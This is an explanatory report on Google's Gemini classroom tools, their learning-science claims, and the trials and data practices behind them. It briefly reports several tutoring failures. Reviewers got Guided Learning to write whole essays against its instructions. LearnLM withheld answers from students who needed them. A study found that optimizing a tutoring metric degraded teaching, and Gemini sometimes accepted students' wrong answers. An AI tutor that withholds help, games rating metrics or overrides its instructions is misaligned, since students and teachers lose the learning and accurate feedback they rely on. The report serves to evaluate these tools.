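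Students would still have other AI tools. Meltzer notes that they can easily use ChatGPT on their own devices. School Chromebooks have also offered Google Lens, a tool in the Chrome browser that searches from an image. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting As* (2025) reported complaints that AI tools, and Lens in particular, had made it impossible to enforce academic honesty in class.

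Teachers who have Class tools can block some of these routes during a lesson by locking the Chromebooks, a feature Mennuti calls Focus Mode. For example, a history teacher could lock the class to a Gemini Notebook of approved sources, so that students use those for research instead of the open web.

The planned lock for Guided Learning would let students ask for help with an assignment while keeping them out of ordinary Gemini and other websites. Chrome Unboxed describes it as a real-time switch, which a teacher could turn on when a class gets stuck halfway through a worksheet.

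The lock covers only the Chromebook during class time, so it doesn't stop students from getting help on a phone in class or with the same worksheet at home. A teacher who needs to know whether a student can solve 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6 alone still has to set a similar problem in class, on paper or on a locked screen without the tutor.

### Guided Learning in Google Search

Students may also get homework answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search results, without opening a chatbot. The Search pilot that Google announced in November is meant to change this for students on school accounts. Meltzer reports that Guided Learning will replace AI Overviews, so a student who searches for a homework problem should get step-by-step questions instead of a summary.

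According to Rojas, Google says the AI will ask questions instead of giving final answers on "complex topics". Rojas does not list the searches that trigger this coaching. It will probably appear for some searches that now produce an AI Overview, such as how to find the volume of a cylinder. It would make little sense for a student who only wants to open the school library's website.

How well the pilot separates searches for simple facts from questions that need thought will affect whether students find the coaching helpful or annoying. A student who searches for the year the American Civil War ended has nothing to work out, so a guiding question would only cause delay. But a student who asks why the war began has a lot to think through, and could easily hand in a summary as the homework answer.

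Even if it separates them well, the change affects only the AI-generated part of the search results. A student may still find the worked solution on a website further down the page, or search again from a personal account.

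## What does Google mean by tools based on learning science?

Learning science is the study of how people learn and which kinds of teaching help them. In June Mennuti described Google's school tools as "AI grounded in learning science", and Google's *AI and learning* called that science "best-in-class". The claim could mean that the tools follow accepted principles of teaching, that experienced teachers consider the AI a good tutor, or that students learn more with it. Google has published a good deal about its principles and teachers' opinions. But only a trial that measures learning can show whether students learn more, because a tool could follow good principles and impress teachers without improving learning.

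### The five principles

Google's researchers judge an AI tutor by five principles. The definitions below follow the rating form they gave to teachers. The researchers tested AI models and did not link the principles to school products, so the last column gives the closest match for each principle.

| Principle | Meaning | Nearest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Managing cognitive load | The tutor presents new material in small, ordered pieces, because working memory holds only a few things at once. | Guided Learning's steps; the short lessons in study notebooks |
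| Active learning | The student has to think and do something with the material, beyond reading or listening. | Guided Learning's questions; practice quizzes |
| Metacognition | The student keeps track of what they understand and finds their own mistakes. | The progress page in study notebooks; Guided Learning's recaps |
| Curiosity | The tutor makes the student want to know more and encourages them when they get stuck. | Open-ended questions, diagrams and videos |
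| Adaptivity | The tutor fits its explanations and help to the student's level and needs. | The diagnostic quiz in study notebooks, and the lessons that change with later results |

Few teachers would object to these principles, but a product can apply them badly. In a 2025 test, Google had five AI models rewrite articles for readers in grades 4, 6, 8 and 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, missing the target by about one grade on average. Yet when Common Sense Media tested the schools' version of Gemini in January 2026, Gemini's answers averaged an 11th-grade reading level, and a sixth grader got the same responses as a high school senior. The model could adjust its writing when given a grade level, but the product did not use the student's age.

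### Productive struggle, retrieval practice and scaffolding

Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Meltzer that Google normally trains models to do the user's work, but that students have to do the work themselves to learn. He said good teaching guides them through "productive struggle".

That idea comes in large part from research on mathematics lessons. Hiebert and Grouws reviewed the research in 2007 and concluded that students understand mathematics better when they have to work at something that isn't obvious but is within their reach. Bellwether (2025), an American education nonprofit, describes productive struggle as a mix of challenge, support and chances to reflect. According to a review of that report by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, too little struggle brings little benefit and too much can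 put students off. The right amount therefore depends on the student. Solving 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6 may be good practice for someone who can multiply out brackets but too hard for someone who doesn't know what x stands for.

Retrieval practice means trying to remember something instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had college students read short passages, then either reread them or write down what they could recall. The students who reread the passages remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves remembered more after a week. A 2007 study by Kang, McDermott and Roediger, which Google's researchers cite, found that short-answer tests with corrections worked best three days later, ahead of multiple-choice tests. These findings support the flashcards in Gemini Notebook more than its audio summaries, provided students try to answer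 before they turn the card over.

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do something they could not yet do alone. Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of a tutor helping children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid. Guided Learning offers plenty of help, but it is less clear when that help stops. A human tutor can step back as a student improves, but a student can open Guided Learning for every problem without being required to try one without it.

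### How Google trained its models to teach

LearnLM is Google's name for its work on training and testing Gemini models for teaching. In *LearnLM*, a technical report from December 2024, Google's LearnLM Team explained that schools and companies wanted very different things from an AI tutor. The right behaviour varied so much with age, subject and culture that the team gave up trying to define one ideal tutor and instead trained the model to follow teaching instructions.

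The team began with example conversations. Each opened with a specific instruction that described the teaching in it, such as to withhold the answer or use a motivating tone. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them.

Next, people rated how well the model's replies followed the instruction. The team used these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies automatically. The team then used reinforcement learning to make the first model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. This worked much better than using the examples alone, probably because the difference between a helpful hint and a giveaway is easier to judge than to write down.

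The team mixed all this with Gemini's ordinary training so that the model would keep its other abilities. Some of the material went into Gemini 2.0, and by May 2025 Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models, so a school that uses Gemini doesn't need a separate LearnLM product.

This training teaches the model to obey a rule such as "give a hint before the answer", but whoever writes the instructions still has to decide how many hints a struggling student should get. The 2024 report argued that teachers or developers should make such choices. In Guided Learning, Google's product team makes them, and the teacher who assigns an activity cannot change them.

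### What teachers thought of the tutoring

For the 2024 report, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a goal, a type of student and instructions for the AI. One student pastes in a faulty Python program and wants a quick fix. Another finds *Hamlet* dry and keeps changing the subject. Experienced tutors played the students, first with one AI system and then with another, without knowing which was which. A separate group of experts then read the transcripts and rated the teaching on 29 points. (The report gives two sizes for each group: 186 or 168 role-players, and 248 or 228 reviewers.)

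The reviewers made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations. On average, they preferred LearnLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 31%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These percentages measure strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful because Google made LearnLM from that model, so the gap reflects the added training. However, the tutors who had played the students had no substantial preference between those two models.

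Google repeated the exercise in May 2025 with newer models. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), also by the LearnLM Team, describes 1,333 blind match-ups between models, which 189 educators carried out and 206 experts judged. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups. When they had to choose which tutor taught better, they picked Gemini 2.5 Pro 82% of the time against GPT-4o, 74% against OpenAI's o3, 71% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% against the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app. It also came first on all five principles.

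Google ran this contest and its own model won, which calls for some caution, but the blind design makes simple favouritism unlikely. The age of the results is a bigger problem for a school choosing a tool now, because all five models have successors. The contest also tested the models without the special instructions and screens of products such as Guided Learning, so its results don't measure how well that mode teaches.

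Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions, but on weaker evidence. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) found that Gemini and ChatGPT were better tutors than the Chinese model DeepSeek, especially when told to teach by asking questions. *TEAS* (2026) rated the quality of Gemini 3 Pro's questioning 2.5 out of 3 and concluded that the score "validate[s] the LearnLM approach". The test had five questions, far too few to support that conclusion.

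### Why good ratings do not show that students learn more

The people who played the students already knew how to study, and often knew the subject. In the 2024 evaluation, they also had to continue for at least ten turns, including five of their own. A real 14-year-old can quit after the second question, so a patient, questioning tutor could earn high marks from reviewers and still teach very little if most students leave before the explanation.

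The 2025 results also depended on who was judging. Educators who had just played the student thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had helped them equally well, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of the ChatGPT model, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a bad tutor. The experts may well be right. Google's researchers cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in active classes but felt they had learned less. The students in that study took a test, so their learning could be compared with their impressions. Neither Google evaluation included a test.

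*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) criticises Google's method more directly. It argues that the evaluation of LearnLM relies on subjective expert judgement and does not directly check whether the model keeps track of where the student is in a course and estimates what the student knows, both of which a tutor must do. Both matter for the lesson plans in study notebooks, and an expert cannot tell from one good conversation whether the next lesson will be the right one.

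Training a model to do well on such measures also risks making it a worse tutor. *The learner who does not learn: when optimizing a pedagogical metric degrades LLM tutoring* (2026) examined Gemini 3.1 Pro but retrained a different, openly available model, Qwen3-32B. The result is a warning about the method and does not show that Google's training made Gemini worse.

Google's researchers largely accept the main objection. The *LearnLM* report calls it "unclear" how well its ratings translate into better learning, and the 2025 report calls for randomised trials, which assign students to different kinds of help by chance and compare what they learn. The marketing is less careful, and a school that reads "grounded in best-in-class learning science" could easily assume that trials had already shown that the tool it is adopting improves learning.

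### A student who only wants the answer

In theory, Google's training handles this student well. The instructions that Google or another developer gives the model take priority over what the student types, so "just tell me" shouldn't override "don't give away the answer". One mathematics teacher in the 2025 contest praised Gemini for getting "a very unwilling student" to do some work.

Common Sense Media's reviewers got Guided Learning to write whole essays, which shows that the instruction does not always work. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, a paper by Google's researchers, describes a deeper problem. It explains that teaching by questions works partly because students trust and respect the teacher. Students tend to see an AI system as a service, so they may be less willing to struggle for it and quicker to look for a shortcut. Google plans to make Guided Learning the default,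 but that doesn't give students a reason to keep using it.

### A student too lost for questions

A student who has never seen brackets multiplied out needs to see an example before they can answer "What do you get when you multiply out 4(x − 3)?" Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in a much-cited 2006 article that beginners learn less when teachers give them little guidance, because searching for a method overloads working memory. Google's 2024 report cites a later book by Kirschner to support its principles.

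Guided Learning partly meets this criticism, since it explains some basics before it asks questions. Google's rating form rewards a tutor that "does not give away answers too quickly", but also one that "does not withhold information unproductively". A model can fail the second criterion by withholding too much to meet the first. One tutor in the 2024 evaluation complained that LearnLM held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

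The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a trial that Google's LearnLM Team ran with Eedi, a British maths-learning company, and published as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM drafted chat messages for students aged 13 to 15, and human tutors checked every message before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with no changes or a tiny one, such as deleting an emoji. Of their edits, 44.3% changed the pace to avoid frustrating the student, which amounts to about one draft in nine.

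Some of those students were lost, and others had understood and wanted to move on. One tutor described LearnLM asking a student who already knew what they were doing to "dig a little deeper" into an answer. The human tutors could see this and cut the questioning short. In Guided Learning, nobody checks the messages before the student sees them, and the teacher reads the transcript only after the student has become frustrated.

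### A confident wrong explanation

None of the five principles requires an explanation to be true, so a reply can be short, friendly, well ordered and full of good questions and still contain an error such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The rating form covers accuracy separately, and reviewers judge it only to the best of their knowledge.

In the Eedi trial, tutors found five factual errors among 3,617 drafted messages, or roughly one in 720. At that rate, a class of 28 in which each student receives ten messages per lesson would see an error about once every two or three lessons. The true rate could be higher, because the tutors looked for errors only in the messages they had edited or rewritten and would have missed any in the messages they had approved. For each problem, Eedi also gave LearnLM the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it, which is much more than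 a student provides by typing in a homework question.

A tutor can also do harm by accepting a student's mistake. In 2025 Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations about maths problems collected by Khan Academy. The model responded correctly to 93.1% of students' right answers but caught only 80.1% of the wrong ones. Newer models may catch more, but if Guided Learning missed even one mistake in twenty, some students would practise the wrong method with the tutor's apparent approval.

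Attempts to make a lesson more interesting can also introduce errors. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, November 2026) describes researchers whose chatbot recommended a game made of square blocks for teaching radius and diameter. The article's opening does not name the chatbot. A maths teacher would notice the problem at once, but a student learning about circles for the first time might not. Teachers can reduce the risk in Guided Learning by attaching their own notes or a worked example, which students can compare with the tutor's explanation.

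## Do AI tutors of this kind improve learning?

Google's June *Launch Guide* overstated the evidence when it described the Classroom version of Guided Learning as "proven to drive learning outcomes". Schools could not yet use that version, and the claim rests on a single trial in Sierra Leone, where students shared devices in lessons that teachers had planned around the Gemini app. The trial found a worthwhile gain in mathematics. Trials of other AI tutors and chatbots have found anything from clear gains to clear harm, depending largely on whether students used the AI to understand the work or to avoid it.

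### The trial in Sierra Leone

The *Launch Guide* links its claim to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, a web page about two studies. Only the Sierra Leone study tested Guided Learning against a comparison group. The full account is in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a technical report written with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the students who are learning least. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the work.

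The trial took place in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. The students were in grades 7 and 8 and aged 13 or older. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, while the others continued with normal lessons. In all, 1,763 students took at least one of the two tests, and the main result comes from the 1,423 who took both.

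Between October and December 2025, Google asked teachers to use the tool in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. The teacher introduced the topic, then students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, one typing and the other taking notes. A class discussion followed. Teachers wrote the opening prompts in advance and put sample questions on the board for students who didn't know what to ask.

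Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. After adjusting for starting scores, the Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That is a good gain for the roughly 15 hours that classes spent with the tool.

Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The number of years is high partly because typical progress in those countries is slow. Google's figures imply about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. In a school system where students learn twice as much in a year, the same gain would equal half as many years.

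### How reliable is the result?

Random assignment and outside testing make this much stronger evidence than experts' ratings of tutoring. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Without the adjustment for starting scores, the gain was 0.216 and not statistically significant. Adjusting was reasonable because the Guided Learning classrooms had started about 0.17 standard deviations behind, but the result needs to be replicated because its statistical significance depends on the adjustment.

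The gain also came entirely from grade 8, where students who used Guided Learning finished about 0.35 standard deviations ahead of their comparison group. Grade 7 students who used it finished 0.08 standard deviations behind theirs. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so chance may explain part of the difference. Google's web page gives a single gain for both grades and omits the separate grade 7 result, which a school with younger students would want to know.

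Students who were already good at maths gained most. The report estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged this "achievement gap" and said the strongest gains should go to the students who need them most. This pattern would be expected if coaching by questions works best for students who can nearly answer them.

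Google's figures for heavier use need particular care. It reports a gain of 0.380 for students who completed the 12 hours, and concludes that students benefited more the more they used the tool. The calculation cannot show that. In effect, the researchers divided the overall gain by the share of students who reached 12 hours:

0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The figure for 12 hours is calculated as if students who did less gained nothing, so it is too high if ten hours also helped. The report's estimate of 0.016 standard deviations per hour is close to the overall gain divided by the average hours of use. To find out whether 20 hours is better than ten, researchers would have to randomly assign students different amounts of time.

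Some students left during the term. According to the technical report, the dropout rate was about three percentage points higher in the comparison classrooms, a small but statistically significant difference. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics experiments, instead lists dropout as unrelated to a student's group. The difference matters little for the result, because even if the extra leavers had all been a full standard deviation from the average, they would have shifted it by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

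A bigger limitation is that the comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of devices, pair work, newly planned lessons and AI. Google's researchers write that the programme was "not a technological fix". A third group doing the same paired lessons with a textbook would have shown how much Gemini added. Each school also had a member of staff from EducAid, a local education charity, to charge the devices and deal with technical problems. Few schools that buy software could expect this help.

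The students could not switch to ordinary Gemini, because Google had locked their accounts to Guided Learning. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. The share of messages from conversations in which students mainly wanted an answer fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. These percentages come from another Gemini model's classifications, so they are less certain than the test scores. They still suggest that students can get used to being coached when they can't easily get a quick answer.

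### Google's studies in Italy and India

The other study on Google's web page involved 700 educators and 9,000 students in the Don Bosco school network in northern Italy. Teachers used Gemini to create and adapt materials. They reported that 80% to 99% of the students in each class mastered the planned skills, such as the geometry of a parabola and writing Java code, and that time spent on administrative work fell by 70%.

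Google collected this evidence through surveys, focus groups and descriptions of more than 560 teaching activities. Google mentions no comparison group, duration or separate test of learning. If 90% of a class can work out the geometry of a parabola after a lesson made with Gemini, that figure means little unless we know how many could do so after the teacher's usual lesson. The study is useful as a collection of teachers' experiences, but it can't show that Gemini improved learning, and it didn't test Guided Learning.

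A larger trial of Guided Learning is under way in India. Its registry entry, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), describes a plan for 9,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8, in 240 classrooms at 16 schools. In 112 of the classrooms, half-hour sessions with Gemini were to replace about a third of the science lessons for 13 weeks. The same teachers were to teach the comparison classes without Gemini.

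With that many classrooms, the trial should reliably detect a gain of 0.144 standard deviations, a little over half the gain in Sierra Leone. The researchers registered the trial in August 2026, four months after lessons began. Registering in advance is better because it prevents researchers from changing the plan after seeing how a trial is going. The August entry listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date of February 2027.

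### AI tutoring with a human in charge

Google's trial with Eedi tested LearnLM, not Guided Learning. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the trial lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students at five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints when they made a mistake and 74 to tutoring by chat.

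The researchers then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. Students saw the same screen in both cases. The researchers looked at whether students corrected their mistake, eventually got a question on the topic right, and could answer the first question on the next topic.

| Help received | Corrected the mistake | Got any follow-up question right | Got the next topic's first question right |
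|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because it shows how students did on a new question without help. LearnLM outperformed written hints by ten percentage points, and the researchers put the probability that it was better at more than 99.9%. It outperformed human tutors by 5.5 points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. This suggests that supervised AI did about as well as a human tutor and may have done better.

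The same 17 tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. Because a student could have LearnLM in one session and a human in the next, the trial also couldn't measure the effect of a full term with either.

The result is hard to apply to Guided Learning because human tutors edited LearnLM's output, so students never experienced it on its own. The trial instead supports using AI to help one human tutor work with several students at once. This was LearnLM's most useful feature according to 82.4% of the tutors, but the researchers couldn't measure how many more students each tutor could help.

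### When practice scores rise and learning does not

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can harm learning comes from a trial in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at one large high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

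Students practised problems in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others could also use "GPT Base", an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but used information from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but then scored 17% lower on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

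These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 30 points out of 100 on both the practice and the test (an invented figure that makes the sums easier), the results would look like this:

| Group | Practice, with any AI help | Test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 30 × 1.48 = 44 | 30 × 0.83 = 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 30 × 2.27 = 68 | 30 × 1.00 = 30 |

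Students scored higher in practice with GPT Base, and much higher with GPT Tutor. On the test, which they took without the tools, GPT Tutor made no difference and GPT Base lowered scores. Practice scores reflect the tool's help as well as the student's ability, so a teacher who saw only those scores would overestimate how much the tools had helped students learn.

Students could get answers from GPT Base, and the researchers concluded that they used it as a "crutch", which would explain the harm it did. The result for GPT Tutor is more surprising because its students received hints, but a hint can also replace some of a student's thinking. A student facing 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6 has to decide what to do first. If the tutor's hint is "start by removing the brackets", the student no longer has to make that decision, and may then do all the algebra correctly but still not know where to begin on the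 test.

GPT Tutor is the closer comparison for Guided Learning. It did not harm students' learning, but six hours with this carefully designed tutor left them no better at maths than six hours with a textbook.

The Sierra Leone trial found a gain with a similar kind of tutor, and several differences from the Turkish trial might explain this. Its students used the tool for more than twice as long, with newer models, and had a class discussion after each session. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI that explains things well may help more there than in a school with plenty of maths teachers. Neither trial can show how much each difference mattered. Still, the Turkish result is a reason for American and European schools to expect a smaller gain than Google's headline figure.

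### Other trials since 2025

An unrestricted chatbot does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the sessions, with a ChatGPT account provided, and only traditional resources such as Wikipedia and the library in the rest.

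Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without help immediately afterwards. The test had five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. A week later, the group allowed AI was still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI.

How long the gains lasted seemed to depend on how students used ChatGPT. Most asked it to explain concepts, and their gains lasted. The 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use it, so the groups may also have differed in ability or interest, which makes this comparison weaker evidence than the main result.

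The study conditions were also more favorable to AI than homework is. The students put their phones away, worked under supervision and knew that their pay depended on their performance. Because everyone had the same time limit, students with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching for information. At home, a 15-year-old who finishes the essay in ten minutes is more likely to spend the other 25 minutes on something else.

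*More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) describes a reading experiment by Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research. Secondary students who took notes without a chatbot understood the texts better than those who used one for help. Note-taking is itself a good way to study, so the experiment doesn't show that using a chatbot is worse than reading alone.

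Some of the encouraging results come from carefully designed tutors or lessons. Google's researchers cite a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a specially built AI tutor outperformed active classroom teaching in a college physics course. They also cite a World Bank trial in Nigeria, where teachers guided students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly concluded that AI tools made for education are producing better results than general chatbots.

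### What the international PISA tests found

PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. The 2025 round covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies and included questions about AI. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026, reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

Students who used AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as summarising texts, drafting or research, scored about 20 points lower on PISA's science scale than those who did not. The OECD average was 482, and the OECD equates 20 points with about a year of schooling.

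The gap was larger for students who relied heavily on AI to draft their writing. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gives average science scores of 509 for students who never or almost never used AI this way and 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day. That 28-point gap is nearly a year and a half of schooling by the OECD's conversion.

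PISA tested each student once, so it cannot show whether those students' scores fell after they started drafting with AI. The gap of a year and a half of learning may have other causes. Students who already found school difficult have more reason to ask a chatbot for a draft, and students who are bored by school may both hand the writing to AI and put little effort into the test. Comparing only students from similar families would not remove this problem, because children with equally wealthy parents can differ a great deal in how well they read.

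The other AI results also make it less likely that AI use simply harms learning. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as those who did not use it. This fits the experiments, in which asking AI for an explanation had a different effect from asking for an answer. It could also mean that different kinds of students use AI in different ways.

Students who regularly used AI for general purposes and had opportunities at school to develop AI literacy (knowing how to use these tools and judge what they produce) tended to score slightly higher in science. The OECD notes that such opportunities are more common among students from advantaged families, who scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged students on average across OECD countries. The higher scores may therefore not be due to lessons in using AI.

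A small difference in who gets the lessons could therefore produce a slightly higher score even if the lessons did nothing. Suppose 35% of students with AI lessons are advantaged and 15% disadvantaged, while both shares are 25% among students without them. That difference alone would lead one to expect the group with lessons to score 8.5 points higher (10% of 85). Schools may have good reasons to teach AI literacy, but this finding doesn't establish that the lessons raise science scores.

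None of these findings is specifically about Gemini. PISA asked about AI chatbots in general and tested students in 2025, before Google released the 2026 tools. American schools have particular reason to be careful with the findings, because the OECD's *Executive Summary* warns that a coverage problem in the United States affects the questionnaire results, the source of the data on AI use.

### Why falling district scores don't prove that Gemini did harm

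Falling test scores in Boston, Denver and New York are a reason to look closely at what has changed in their schools, but they cannot by themselves show that Gemini is the cause.

Test scores were falling before students had chatbots. Average reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. In the United States, maths scores for 15-year-olds fell by 13 points between the last PISA round before the pandemic and the 2022 round, then showed no significant change by 2025, according to K-12 Dive. Chatbots spread through schools mostly between 2022 and 2025. But US reading scores fell by 14 points in those years, the same as the average fall across the OECD.

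Results from other countries are another reason for caution. From 2022 to 2025, science scores rose by 12 points in the United Kingdom and 18 in Türkiye, although students in both countries could also use chatbots. In the full OECD report, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann wrote that weaker reading had coincided with more screen time and less reading for pleasure. A city's average can also change because of absences, new arrivals, staff shortages or a new version of the test.

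Some of Google's tools cannot have affected the results of tests taken in spring 2026, because schools could not yet give students under 18 the Gemini tab in Classroom, study notebooks or Guided Learning assignments. The ordinary Gemini app was already available, but so were ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search, which students could use whether or not their district had turned Gemini on.

A district's average score mixes students who used Gemini every day with students who never opened it. A better test would compare similar schools that turned it on at different times. If scores fell by four points both in schools that had Gemini and in schools still waiting for it, Gemini would not explain the fall. If they fell by four points in the first group and one in the second, the three-point difference would be worth investigating, provided scores in the two groups had been following the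 same trend beforehand.

Such a comparison could also reveal harm that doesn't show up in a city's average score. For example, Gemini might help students who ask it for explanations and hold back those who ask it for answers, leaving the average little changed. The Turkish trial gives districts good reason to check for this. They could start by comparing students' homework marks with their results on supervised tests, since the gap between the two widened among students with GPT Base in the trial.

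### Which of Google's tools have researchers tested?

Guided Learning in the Gemini app is the only main student tool with a completed trial on Google's impact page. The table compares the tools schools can use with the closest evidence from these trials.

| Tool | Nearest trial evidence | How schools' use differs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Learning in the Gemini app | Sierra Leone | Students may be alone, without a planned lesson, and may be able to switch to ordinary Gemini |
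| Guided Learning in Classroom | Sierra Leone | Teachers attach documents and receive AI summaries, neither of which was part of the trial |
| Ordinary Gemini app | Trials of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | A different company's models, with both good and bad results |
| Study notebooks | None on Google's impact page | No trial result for the diagnostic quiz or the changing lesson plan |
| Gemini Notebook | None on Google's impact page | No trial result for assigned notebooks or the study aids made from them |

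The Eedi trial does not match any tool in the table, because human tutors supervised the AI.

Google plans to run Gemini in Guided Learning mode for students. If students cannot turn the mode off, everyday use would be closer to the Sierra Leone trial, but the mode would not supply the trial's planned lesson, partner or class discussion. Teachers who want to stay close to what worked could add these at no cost, and Google has published the trial's training materials.

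No trial has shown whether the reports for teachers help. In Sierra Leone, the researchers could not link conversations to individual students' test results, because pairs of students shared devices. A report might help a teacher find the students who add fractions incorrectly, or it might take up time the teacher would have spent reading students' work. To find out, a trial would have to give two groups of classes the same AI activity and give the reports to only one group's teachers. The trial in India won't answer this for the Classroom version, because its lessons were due to end on 18 September, more than six weeks before Google released that version.

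## What happens to the student data the tools use?

In its contract with schools, Google promises not to use students' work or chats for advertising, or to train its generative AI models on them without the school's permission. That promise has exceptions, and it doesn't limit what the school can see. Teachers can read conversations from many of the activities they assign, and administrators can search students' Gemini chats, in some schools even after students delete them.

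### What the tools record, and who can see it

| Tool | What it reads or records | Who can see it | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom app in Gemini | Reads assignments, grades and materials; records the teacher's chat | The teacher and administrators | Chats: 18 months by default |
| Gemini app, including Guided Learning | The student's messages and uploads; from the Gemini tab, also an assignment's title, instructions and materials | The student and administrators | Chats: 18 months by default |
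| Guided Learning assignment | The teacher's documents and the student's conversation | The student and teacher; probably administrators | Probably as for the Gemini app |
| Study notebook | The student's goal, uploads, quiz results and progress | The student; teachers too in the planned assigned version | No separate period in Google's retention table |
| Assigned Gemini Notebook | Copies of the sources, and the student's chats | The student and teacher; some administrators, temporarily | Sources: until deletion or the end of the contract |
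| Student's own Gemini Notebook | Copies of the sources, and the student's chats | The student; administrators can export notebook data | Sources: until deletion or the end of the contract |

Most of these retention periods come from the privacy guide that Google publishes for schools and businesses. Administrators can set Gemini app chats to expire after 3, 18 or 36 months. If they turn chat history off, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours to run the service and process feedback.

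The guide lists Gemini Notebook chats as "Not retained after session ends". That can no longer be right for assigned notebooks, because teachers can now open the transcripts when the school saves Gemini activity. A school that copied the entry into a letter to parents should correct the letter.

A student's own notebook is private from teachers but not from the school. Google's main contract for schools lets administrators "access, monitor, use, modify, withhold, or disclose" any data available to a user. According to the privacy guide, Google's human reviewers do not read school chats or uploads without permission. But the contract allows Google to investigate possible breaches of its acceptable-use policy, "which may include reviewing Customer Data".

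Students may forget how many people can read what they type. The assigned version of Guided Learning opens with a notice that the teacher can read the responses, but a student who tells it they can't concentrate because their parents are separating is probably not thinking of the teacher.

### Deleted and temporary chats

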